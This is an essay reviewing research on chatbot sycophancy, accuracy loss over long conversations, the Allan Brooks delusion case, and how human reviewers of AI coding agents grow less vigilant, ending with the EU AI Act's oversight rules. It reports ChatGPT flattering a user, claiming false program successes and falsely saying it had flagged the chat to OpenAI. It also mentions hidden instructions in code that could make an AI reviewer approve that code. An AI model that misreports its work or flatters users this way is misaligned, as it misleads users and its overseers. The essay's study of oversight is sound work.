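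Kindness itself may not have been the harmful part. The researchers' definition of warmth included "validating language" as well as empathy and informality, so the models may have learned to validate whatever users said. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (October 2026) found some support for this explanation in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using an AI judge that rewarded replies for showing a particular value, such as supportiveness. For supportiveness, the judge was instructed to reward replies that validated the user's views and penalise replies that challenged them. The resulting model wrongly agreed with users about 6 points more often than one trained to show the opposite of supportiveness.

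Across the 20 values the researchers chose as likely to encourage sycophancy, the average difference was 3 points, while 20 values chosen at random had mixed effects. A developer might therefore avoid much of the harm by defining support to allow disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies.

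Neither study involved training a leading 2026 model to be warm, so the size of the effect in current chatbots is unknown. Companies may also use better training methods than the researchers did. When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed models to be warm instead of training them to be, the extra errors were fewer and less consistent.

### What a system knows about its user

A chatbot can also become more sycophantic as it learns about the person using it. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending it an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each post ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?", and the researchers counted a reply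 as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

Without any information about the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic replies 30% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 36% of the time. Giving the models a short profile based on a student's conversations raised these rates by 45 and 33 percentage points, respectively. Giving them the conversations instead raised the rates by only 12 and 2 points. GPT 5.1, released in November 2025, was sycophantic 41% of the time without user information and showed no significant change with either the profile or the conversations.

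The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain part of their effect. The conflicts also weren't the students' own, so the experiment can't show how a model would judge a quarrel that a user had been describing to it for two weeks.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including several from 2026, on nearly 3,300 messages designed to get a model to agree when it should correct or question the user. The researchers attributed the messages to invented characters and varied what the model saw before each one. The long conversations in the table were about 32,000 tokens each, or roughly 24,000 words.

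| What the model saw before the message | Change in wrongful agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A profile of the user | +7.0 |
| A profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.5 |
| A profile, then a long conversation about maths, science and coding | +2.4 |
| A long conversation revealing someone's personal details, with no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| A long conversation about maths, science and coding, with no profile | −1.5 |

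A long technical conversation slightly reduced the models' wrongful agreement, so length alone did not make them more sycophantic. A programmer who works with a coding agent all day may therefore be at less risk from sycophancy than someone who spends an hour confiding in a chatbot that stores information about them.

Newer models differ widely. The profile increased wrongful agreement in all 14, but by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21.4 in the much older GPT-4o Mini. The average effect was almost the same for high-stakes and medium-stakes claims.

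The user's attitude mattered more than the profile. Before the models had any personal information, they wrongly agreed with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of messages from users who seemed open to it. People deeply invested in an idea may be the least willing to hear objections, and therefore the least likely to get them. However, the researchers wrote these messages to provoke sycophancy, so the rates are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use.

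### When a task takes many messages

Accuracy can also fall for reasons unrelated to pleasing the user. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, May 2025) took 600 tasks that a model could do from a single message and split the instructions across several messages. In one problem, someone makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long it takes to have 60. The answer is five hours. In the split version, the melting may come up last, and a model that answers before then will say three hours and have to correct itself.

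Splitting the instructions across several messages reduced the scores of 15 models by an average of 39%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, fell from solving 97% of coding tasks to 68%. When the researchers put the pieces back into one message, the models did almost as well as with the original instructions, so the wording didn't cause the drop. The models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too soon and then relied on it even after receiving more information.

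The models' consistency declined more than their ability. Their best attempts at a task got about 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. This makes it harder for users to judge how much to trust the models, because someone who has had several good conversations has little warning of a bad one.

An AI model played the user in these simulations, and the conversations involved no emotion or personal investment. The results are relevant to emotional conversations only if upset people tend to explain their problems bit by bit. That seems likely, but the experiment didn't test it.

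Several 2026 studies found that newer models still lose accuracy over several messages, though by very different amounts:

- In March, *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) reported the effect of giving models the options for a multiple-choice question one at a time. Accuracy fell by 29.4 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 16.8 for GPT-4o, but by only 2.3 for GPT-5.2.
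- Also in March, *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) reported that GPT-5 scored 75.2 on patients' first questions and 59.0 on their first follow-ups. The follow-ups may simply have been harder.
- In September, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated Laban's test on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. How much they lost when the instructions came in pieces depended on the model and the task, and doing better with a single message did not mean a model held up better over several.
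- The same month, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that ten models answering questions from memory scored 17% lower on average over several messages.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's earlier replies make its final answer worse. When they replaced each of those replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model answer again, scores rose by less than 3 points on average, so the earlier replies explain only a small part of the loss. But one bad reply can matter a lot. In 237 conversations that had gone badly, the researchers replaced one earlier reply at a time, and in 64% of the conversations at least one replacement improved the result. They tried about six replacements per conversation, so some of the improvements may have been luck.

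### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

One of the best-documented cases of a long collaboration with a chatbot ending in a false belief began in May 2025 with a question about pi. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reprints a New York Times investigation based on the full chat history of Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter from near Toronto. Brooks had used chatbots for a couple of years, asking ChatGPT for recipes, help when his dog ate a shepherd's pie, and advice during his divorce. "I always felt like it was right," he said, and his trust in it grew.

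After his son showed him a video about pi, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number. When the conversation moved on to physics, he remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed too limited. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful" and later called his vague idea about time and mathematics "revolutionary." Brooks had not finished high school and was sceptical. Eight hours after his first question, he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, such as Leonardo da Vinci.

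Over the next three weeks, Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. He also asked for proof, and ChatGPT wrote some real programs to test the theory. These made little progress, but ChatGPT reported success anyway, and even claimed to have broken the encryption that protects global payments. Brooks didn't know enough to spot the false results. On ChatGPT's advice, he warned security professionals and government agencies. When almost nobody replied, ChatGPT told him this was because his findings were so serious.

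Michigan Public (2026) reports that Brooks began to doubt the discovery when nobody responded. He asked ChatGPT once more whether the whole thing was a hallucination, and it assured him that the work was sound. He then consulted Google's Gemini, which put the chance that the claims were true at close to zero, and he lost his remaining confidence in them. When he took this back to ChatGPT, it said after a long exchange that the discovery wasn't real.

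Brooks checked ChatGPT's claims far more often than most users do, but he usually checked them by asking ChatGPT. Fifty reassurances from one conversation are not independent evidence, because each reply depended on what ChatGPT had already told him. His years of asking ordinary questions may also have misled him. Getting good recipes from a chatbot is a fair reason to trust its recipes, but very weak evidence that it can recognise a breakthrough in mathematics.

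Gemini probably succeeded because Brooks gave it the whole story at once, without a history of encouragement, rather than because it was a better model. When the journalists gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the middle of the ChatGPT conversation, both continued it much as ChatGPT had. Starting a new conversation, or asking someone who hasn't followed the old one, may be a better check than asking again in the same conversation.

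Even expert knowledge of AI gave limited protection from ChatGPT's claims. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes an analysis of Brooks's chats by Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years. After Brooks's belief collapsed, ChatGPT repeatedly told him that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for human review. It had no way of doing so, but it was so insistent that Adler asked OpenAI whether it had gained that ability. Adler also found that OpenAI already had tools that could detect ChatGPT's excessive validation of Brooks, but had not connected them to its other safety measures. OpenAI replied that Brooks had used an earlier version and that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

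### What chat logs can and cannot show

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, March 2026) analyses 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. An AI model labelled the messages, and its labels agreed moderately well with human readers' labels. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% attributed great significance to the user or their ideas. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, and about 12% were with GPT-5, which was also sometimes sycophantic.

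The study had no comparison group of people who used chatbots just as heavily without harm. Chatbots may have flattered such people just as often, in which case flattery alone can't explain why these 19 became deluded. The researchers also excluded chat logs with no sign of delusions, so their sample can't show how often heavy use leads to delusions.

Other counts don't settle this either. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites almost 300 cases collected by the Human Line Project, a support organisation, at a time when ChatGPT alone had hundreds of millions of weekly users. Dividing the cases by the users would not give a true rate, because many harmed people may never contact the project, and chatbots may not have caused every case it has recorded. AI companies have much better data, but Adler, quoted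 by Santa Clara University, warns that they are more inclined to publish results that make them look good.

Intense use could also be a symptom of a delusion rather than its cause. Brooks talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours in 21 days, or about 14 hours a day. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chats saw signs of a manic episode, which can itself make people talk for hours without sleeping. Brooks's therapist disagreed and did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. In the 19 logs, conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to express it.

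### Can sycophancy mislead a careful reasoner?

Chandra and colleagues used a simulation to test whether sycophancy alone could create a false belief. Their simulated user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one, and in each round tells the chatbot which seems right. The chatbot then reports one piece of evidence. An impartial chatbot picks it at random, while a sycophantic one picks, or invents, whatever best supports what the user just said. The user weighs each piece of evidence correctly but assumes the chatbot is impartial.

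Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of the claim it supports by 1.5, so a user who starts at 50% confidence in a false claim becomes over 99% confident after seeing 12 more pieces for it than against it (1.5^12 gives odds of about 130 to 1). This almost never happened within 100 rounds with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the simulated conversations with one that was always sycophantic. The user's first guess influences the evidence, which influences the next guess, so a small initial leaning can grow into near-certainty.

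Restricting the chatbot to true statements made this less common but did not prevent it, because the chatbot could still select which truths to report. A chatbot could therefore leave its user with a false belief even if everything it said was true, and tests that score single answers would not detect this. Warning the user about sycophancy also helped but did not solve the problem.

The simulation shows that sycophancy can cause such beliefs under these assumptions, but not that it caused them in any real case. The simulated user also gets evidence only from the chatbot, whereas Brooks had other sources, which ended his delusion. His friends were less help because some of them got caught up in the story too.

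The philosopher Lucy Osler (2026) argues in *Hallucinating with AI* that people and chatbots can build false beliefs together. Osler starts from distributed cognition, the idea that thinking can be spread across a person and their tools, as when someone relies on a notebook to remember things. A chatbot can introduce errors into this process, or it can confirm and elaborate a false idea the person already had. Osler thinks chatbots are especially seductive because they act as both a tool and a companion, and unlike a notebook, they can praise a person's ideas. This fits Brooks's case well, since he supplied a vague idea and ChatGPT supplied the theory's name, the programs and the supposed results.

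But it may be enough to say that Brooks believed an unreliable source. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, so he didn't rely on it as unquestioningly as people rely on their own notebooks. Saying that he and ChatGPT built the belief together could also make them sound like equal partners, when ChatGPT had nothing to lose and OpenAI could have changed how the chatbot behaved.

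Osler could reply that a chatbot, unlike a bad newspaper, adapts its story to each reader. Chandra and colleagues include this important difference in their simulation while still treating the chatbot as a separate source of information. Mutual reinforcement between a user and a chatbot can therefore explain how a false belief grows, whether or not the two share any thinking.

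## What happens when supervisors work closely with the AI they oversee

Part of an operator's job is to catch a system's mistakes, but many operators work with the same system every day and may grow fond of it or stop looking closely. The evidence on operators comes mainly from soldiers who use robots and programmers who supervise AI coding agents. The studies of programmers often record what people approved but rarely establish whether the approvals were mistakes.

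### Attachment in bomb-disposal teams

Carpenter (2013), in *The Quiet Professional*, interviewed 23 members of US military bomb-disposal teams about the robots they used every day to inspect and disable explosives. They all described the robots as mechanical tools. Yet Armstrong, in *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, reports that many had named theirs, usually after a celebrity, wife or girlfriend. When an explosion destroyed a robot, they were angry at losing expensive equipment, but some also felt sad, and a few mentioned holding a funeral. Even so, they told Carpenter that the risk of losing a robot did not affect whether they sent it into danger.

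Carpenter found little support for the closeness view, which holds that people who are fond of a partner judge its performance more favorably. Soldiers did not expect the same things of robots as of human teammates, even when they attributed human traits to the robots.

The interviews suggest that people can be attached to a machine without over-relying on it. However, the soldiers had few opportunities to over-rely on these robots, because they largely steered them remotely and so received few recommendations that could be wrong. A soldier who cares too much about such a robot is more likely to hold it back and put a person at risk instead. Carpenter fears that this kind of under-reliance will happen as robots come to look more like people or animals.

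The soldiers were also judging their own decisions, and people may not notice when affection influences them. Armstrong reports that some operators saw the robot as an extension of themselves and felt that its faults reflected badly on them. Someone who feels this way about a system has reason both to fix its faults and to play them down.

### Code reviewers who approve more over time

AI agents now submit changes to shared software projects, where a human reviewer can approve a change, request revisions or just comment. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these changes. They completed 11,429 reviews in total over about seven months in 2025. The table compares the first and last tenths of the reviewers' experience.

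| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested revisions | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Only commented (the remainder) | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, while comments per review fell by 22%. When Yu and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the average approval rate rose less, from 30.5% to 36.6%. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%. The increase was statistically clear only for changes written by GitHub Copilot, the agent with the most reviewers.

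Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers got used to the agents' code and inspected it less as their workload grew, which is what the routine view predicts. But approvals would also rise if the code improved, or if reviewers learned that it was better than they had first thought.

The researchers collected 11,415 reviews of human-written code from the same projects to test whether reviewers had become more lenient in general. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' changes and 37.8% of the human ones. By June, the human rate had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents was about 10 points higher. General fatigue or leniency should have raised both rates, so something specific to the agents' code, or to how people reviewed it, must have changed.

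This comparison is stronger evidence against general leniency than against improvement by the agents, because better agents would also raise approval of their code without changing approval of human code. The fall in the approval rate for human code is harder to explain. Programmers may have given the easy jobs to agents and kept the difficult ones, which would make the agents look better by comparison. The researchers also compared the two kinds of code by month, because only 26 reviewers had reviewed enough of the agents' code in both periods to be compared individually.

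Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the date, since an update to an agent should affect all its reviewers at once. Approval rose with the number of changes a person had reviewed but hardly at all with the date. The two effects are hard to tell apart, though, because each reviewer's experience grows over time and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews. Reviewers who also assign the agents' tasks may have learned which ones the agents do well, in which case the code would have improved with the reviewer's experience, whatever the date.

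Settling the question requires a direct measure of the code's quality, which the study lacks. Suppose 30 of every 100 changes deserved approval at the start, and reviewers were approving 42 by the end. If 45 deserved approval by then, all 42 approvals could have been correct. If the number was still 30, at least 12 were mistakes.

The fall in comments doesn't settle whether reviewers trusted the agents too much, either. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −.56), and the researchers argue that people who had rationally raised their opinion of the agents would have kept inspecting just as closely. But reviewers have less to say about good code, and, as Lijo's formula shows, a lower error rate justifies less checking. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this includes time spent in the queue, so it doesn't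 show how closely people looked.

Even in the last tenth, reviewers withheld approval from more than half of the changes. Nobody asked them how much they trusted or liked the agents, so a supporter of the closeness view could attribute the increase to fondness. But routine and better code are simpler explanations, because reviewing a proposed change involves much less conversation than working with a chatbot.

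### Experienced users of a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked permission for each action by default, but users could let it proceed automatically and interrupt when something looked wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

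More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace step-by-step approval with active monitoring. The increase in interruptions is evidence against the simplest version of the routine view, that people who stop approving each action stop paying attention altogether.

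However, the increase in interruptions is less reassuring than it looks. Someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, so some of the extra interruptions may only replace refusals. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The Decoder concludes from the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". They still let about 91% of turns run without interrupting.

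Users don't always interrupt because they have caught an error, either. In Anthropic's analysis, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users had received enough help to continue alone. Nobody counted the errors users missed, so the figures can't show whether experienced users caught a larger share of errors. People who were unhappy with Claude may also have left before reaching 750 sessions.

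Giving an agent more freedom can be sensible if the user gets better results. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that each instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Novices achieved verified success in 15% of sessions, and users with at least intermediate expertise in 28% to 33%. The people who delegated most therefore tended to succeed more often, which is consistent with the track-record view.

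But this was expertise in the task, such as accounting or a programming language, not experience with Claude. An AI model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, so a smooth session might have made the user look more expert.

In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands planted among ordinary permission requests. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the result while promoting an alternative to manual approval, so it had a commercial interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The testers also worked in a test environment and might have checked more carefully if their own files had been at risk.

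### Careful people who approve without looking

Someone can supervise one part of an agent's work closely and neglect another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or reading a file, without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

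Reviewing an agent's code and deciding whether to permit its actions are different checks because an action can do damage that never appears in the code. For example, a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password. A company that tests how well its staff review code could still know very little about how they handle an agent's requests for permission.

Awareness of risks was associated with less careful review. Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action.

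Awareness of the risks probably doesn't make people careless. People who approve actions freely may learn the risks by running into more problems, or people who know the risks may be more willing to admit their lapses. Approving actions without looking can also be reasonable if the agent has no access to anything important. But developers who gave agents more freedom did not report using more safeguards to compensate.

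The survey relied on developers' own accounts of their habits, and its sample did not represent developers in general. It asked about approval, not missed errors, so it measured a possible cause of overreliance more than overreliance itself. Line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code may help. Developers who inspected them were less likely to approve several sensitive types of action without close review. Perhaps people check more when they have something specific to look at, although careful people may also be more likely to inspect such comparisons.

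### People who build and evaluate AI models

Staff at AI companies use their own models for long hours and may have a personal interest in their success, which could lead them to overtrust the models. They also know how the models work and see many of their failures, which might make them more cautious. If they misjudge a model, the mistake could affect everyone who later uses it.

In Anthropic's data on its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff who supervised Claude less as it improved would be behaving as the track-record view predicts. But Anthropic did not compare staff's expectations with the results, and Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded. If Claude misses the same faults when grading code as when writing it, the measured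 success rate will be too high.

*How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups held in late 2023 with 30 American technology workers, only four of whom worked on training models. The groups discussed the risks of humanlike AI for workers and society, but people can describe overtrust as a danger for others without recognising it in themselves.

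In METR's survey of technical workers, METR's own staff reported smaller gains from AI than other groups did. That might mean they were better calibrated, but METR did not measure how much AI had actually helped them. None of these studies measures the calibration of people who build or evaluate the models they use every day, so we can't conclude from them that such people overtrust their models, or that expertise protects them from doing so.

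### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Outcome feedback has the best experimental support, because people in the advisor experiments relied much less on a bad advisor when they learned the right answers. For a code reviewer, feedback could mean learning which approved changes later caused faults. Yu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers their approval rates over time alongside defect data, but did not test this.

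Such a display would include only the faults that somebody found. A reviewer who approved code with an undiscovered security hole would get favorable feedback, and might check less as a result. Feedback also made people more likely to accept a good advisor's rare mistakes. Feedback should therefore improve a supervisor's general opinion of a system more than their ability to spot a particular error.

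Planted errors can reveal what ordinary feedback misses, because the person who planted them knows where they are. Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors (60%) and finds 6 real errors in the same period. If the real errors were equally hard to spot, there were probably about 10 (6 / 0.6), and the reviewer missed about 4.

A small test gives only a rough estimate, though. Catching 12 of 20 planted errors is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 81%, so the number of real errors could have been from 7 to 17. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who easily spots an absurd command may still miss a subtle flaw in a calculation.

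Anthropic's test shows that a company can measure reviewers' attention by planting errors and counting how many they catch. It doesn't show that regular tests would make reviewers catch more. The 1993 flight simulations give some indirect support for that idea, because people monitored automation better when its reliability varied. But Bainbridge warned that artificial faults would make operators distrust the system. Telling reviewers afterwards which errors were planted might reduce this distrust, since they would know the system hadn't made them.

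Yu and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers, so that nobody reviews too much of the agents' code. This would help if people inspect less as they gain experience. But the study shows only that newer reviewers approved less, not that they made better decisions. If they rejected more good code as well as more bad code, rotation would slow the work without improving it much. New reviewers may also know less about the project.

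Moving reviewers from one agent to another may help even less. Among people who reviewed several agents' work, approval rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin (9.4, 9.8 and 8.7 points). These estimates are rough, but they suggest that people carry the habit of approving from one agent to the next. If so, a reviewer might need a break from all AI-written code.

Yu and colleagues also suggest having someone double-check the work of reviewers who approve many changes in a row. This would be a useful way to choose what to check, but a long run of approvals isn't evidence of carelessness. If 95% of an agent's changes deserve approval, a perfect reviewer has about a 36% chance of correctly approving the next 20 in a row (0.95^20), and with a very good agent, long runs would be normal.

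Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice makes overreliance easier to measure, but does not reliably prevent it. Participants in the simulated drone strikes answered first and still changed many correct answers when the robot disagreed. Those experiments had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so deciding first may have helped somewhat.

The method is also harder to apply to long tasks. A doctor can write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, but a programmer can't write 2,000 lines of code just to compare them with an agent's version. The programmer could instead write down which files the agent should change and what tests the result must pass. This would make unexpected changes easier to notice, though not errors in the programmer's own plan.

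Independent evaluation does not rely on the impressions of the person who works with the system. METR's trial, for instance, showed that developers had misjudged their speed and had not noticed the mistake in their daily work. An evaluator can score an agent's work against known answers or run tests that neither the agent nor its user has seen. The result applies only to the version and tasks tested, so someone has to repeat the evaluation when either changes.

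Adding a second reviewer doesn't guarantee an independent check. Two reviewers who each miss 40% of errors will together miss only 16% if their misses are unrelated, but still 40% if the same convincing explanation misleads them both. In Skitka's flight simulations, adding a second crew member did not significantly reduce errors, perhaps because both people used the same aid. A reviewer who works separately and hasn't read the agent's account of its own work should be more useful.

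Feedback and independent evaluation can correct a supervisor's false beliefs about the system. Planted errors can reveal that a supervisor is not paying attention, even if their beliefs about the system are accurate. The experiments on verification tools suggest that reminders alone are not enough.

### The case for replacing routine human review

If people check AI-written code poorly, companies could stop asking them to check most of it. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that AI agents can now find defects, enforce standards and explain changes more cheaply than human reviewers. Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and the amount of code they have to read keeps growing as AI speeds up coding. Monperrus expects human reviewers either to delay the work or to approve it without checking it carefully.

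Monperrus proposes that a separate AI agent review each routine change. People would still approve high-risk changes, unusual designs and code for which the law requires a named person to take responsibility, and would handle cases the reviewing agent flagged as uncertain. The proposal reserves people's attention for the decisions where it matters most, which fits the evidence that they attend poorly to long series of similar requests.

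Monperrus's argument is strongest on workload. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. The argument is weaker on the claim that human review provides no real assurance. Monperrus supports that claim partly with a 2015 paper on code review at Microsoft, which predates coding agents. The reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study approved more over time but still withheld approval from most changes.

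Monperrus also relies on agents' success at fixing real software problems, with the best solving more than 80% of the tasks in a standard test. Writing a fix that passes existing tests is a different skill from noticing a fault that no test covers. But other studies Monperrus cites examined AI reviewers directly and found their comments comparable to trained people's in many cases.

Critics can reply that two AI agents may share blind spots, especially if they come from the same family of models, so the reviewer may miss the errors the writer tends to make. Monperrus accepts this risk and recommends using several different models, with specialised ones for security. An attacker could also hide instructions in the code to make the reviewing agent approve it. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has fully solved this problem.

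The value of human review therefore depends on which errors people catch, as well as how many. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 90 of 100 errors and a person catches 20. If all 20 are among the 90, the person adds nothing. If the errors each one misses are unrelated, the person will catch about 2 of the 10 the AI missed, and someone who notices different kinds of problems than the AI does could catch all 10. A company that compared only the totals would learn little about whether it could safely do without the person.

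If people handle only flagged cases, nobody will look at a change that the reviewing agent is confidently wrong about, because the agent won't flag it. People who rarely read routine code may also become worse at judging the difficult cases that reach them.

As a compromise, people could examine a random sample of the changes that the AI reviewer approved, with enough time to do it properly. If they found no serious error in 299 changes, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of approved changes contained one, provided the people checking would have recognised such an error. This would take much less time than reading everything, and the company could compare the measured error rate with how much its staff trust the AI reviewer. A 1% error rate would still be far too high for changes where one mistake could be disastrous, so people would need to check each of those.

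### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* will require providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, including by understanding their limits, overriding their output and stopping them. It will also require providers to help overseers stay aware that they may accept the output automatically or trust it too much, which the law calls automation bias.

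Article 14 does not yet apply. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The original date for these uses was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI covered by EU product safety law, such as AI in medical devices, Article 14 will apply from 2 August 2028. Ordinary programming is not among these examples, so many people who supervise coding agents may fall outside the rule.

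The evidence suggests that making people aware of automation bias will help only a little. The training in Skitka's second experiment had only a partial effect. Wu and colleagues found no sign in their survey that developers who knew about security problems were more careful, although knowing that agents cause problems is different from knowing that you tend to overlook them.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law concentrates on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a provider can warn a hospital's staff about overreliance, but the hospital decides how many cases each person must check in an hour.

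Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, except in some police, border and asylum work. Separate checks are better than having two people look together, but both would still see the same proposed match. If the system picks out a stranger who closely resembles the suspect, both may make the same mistake.
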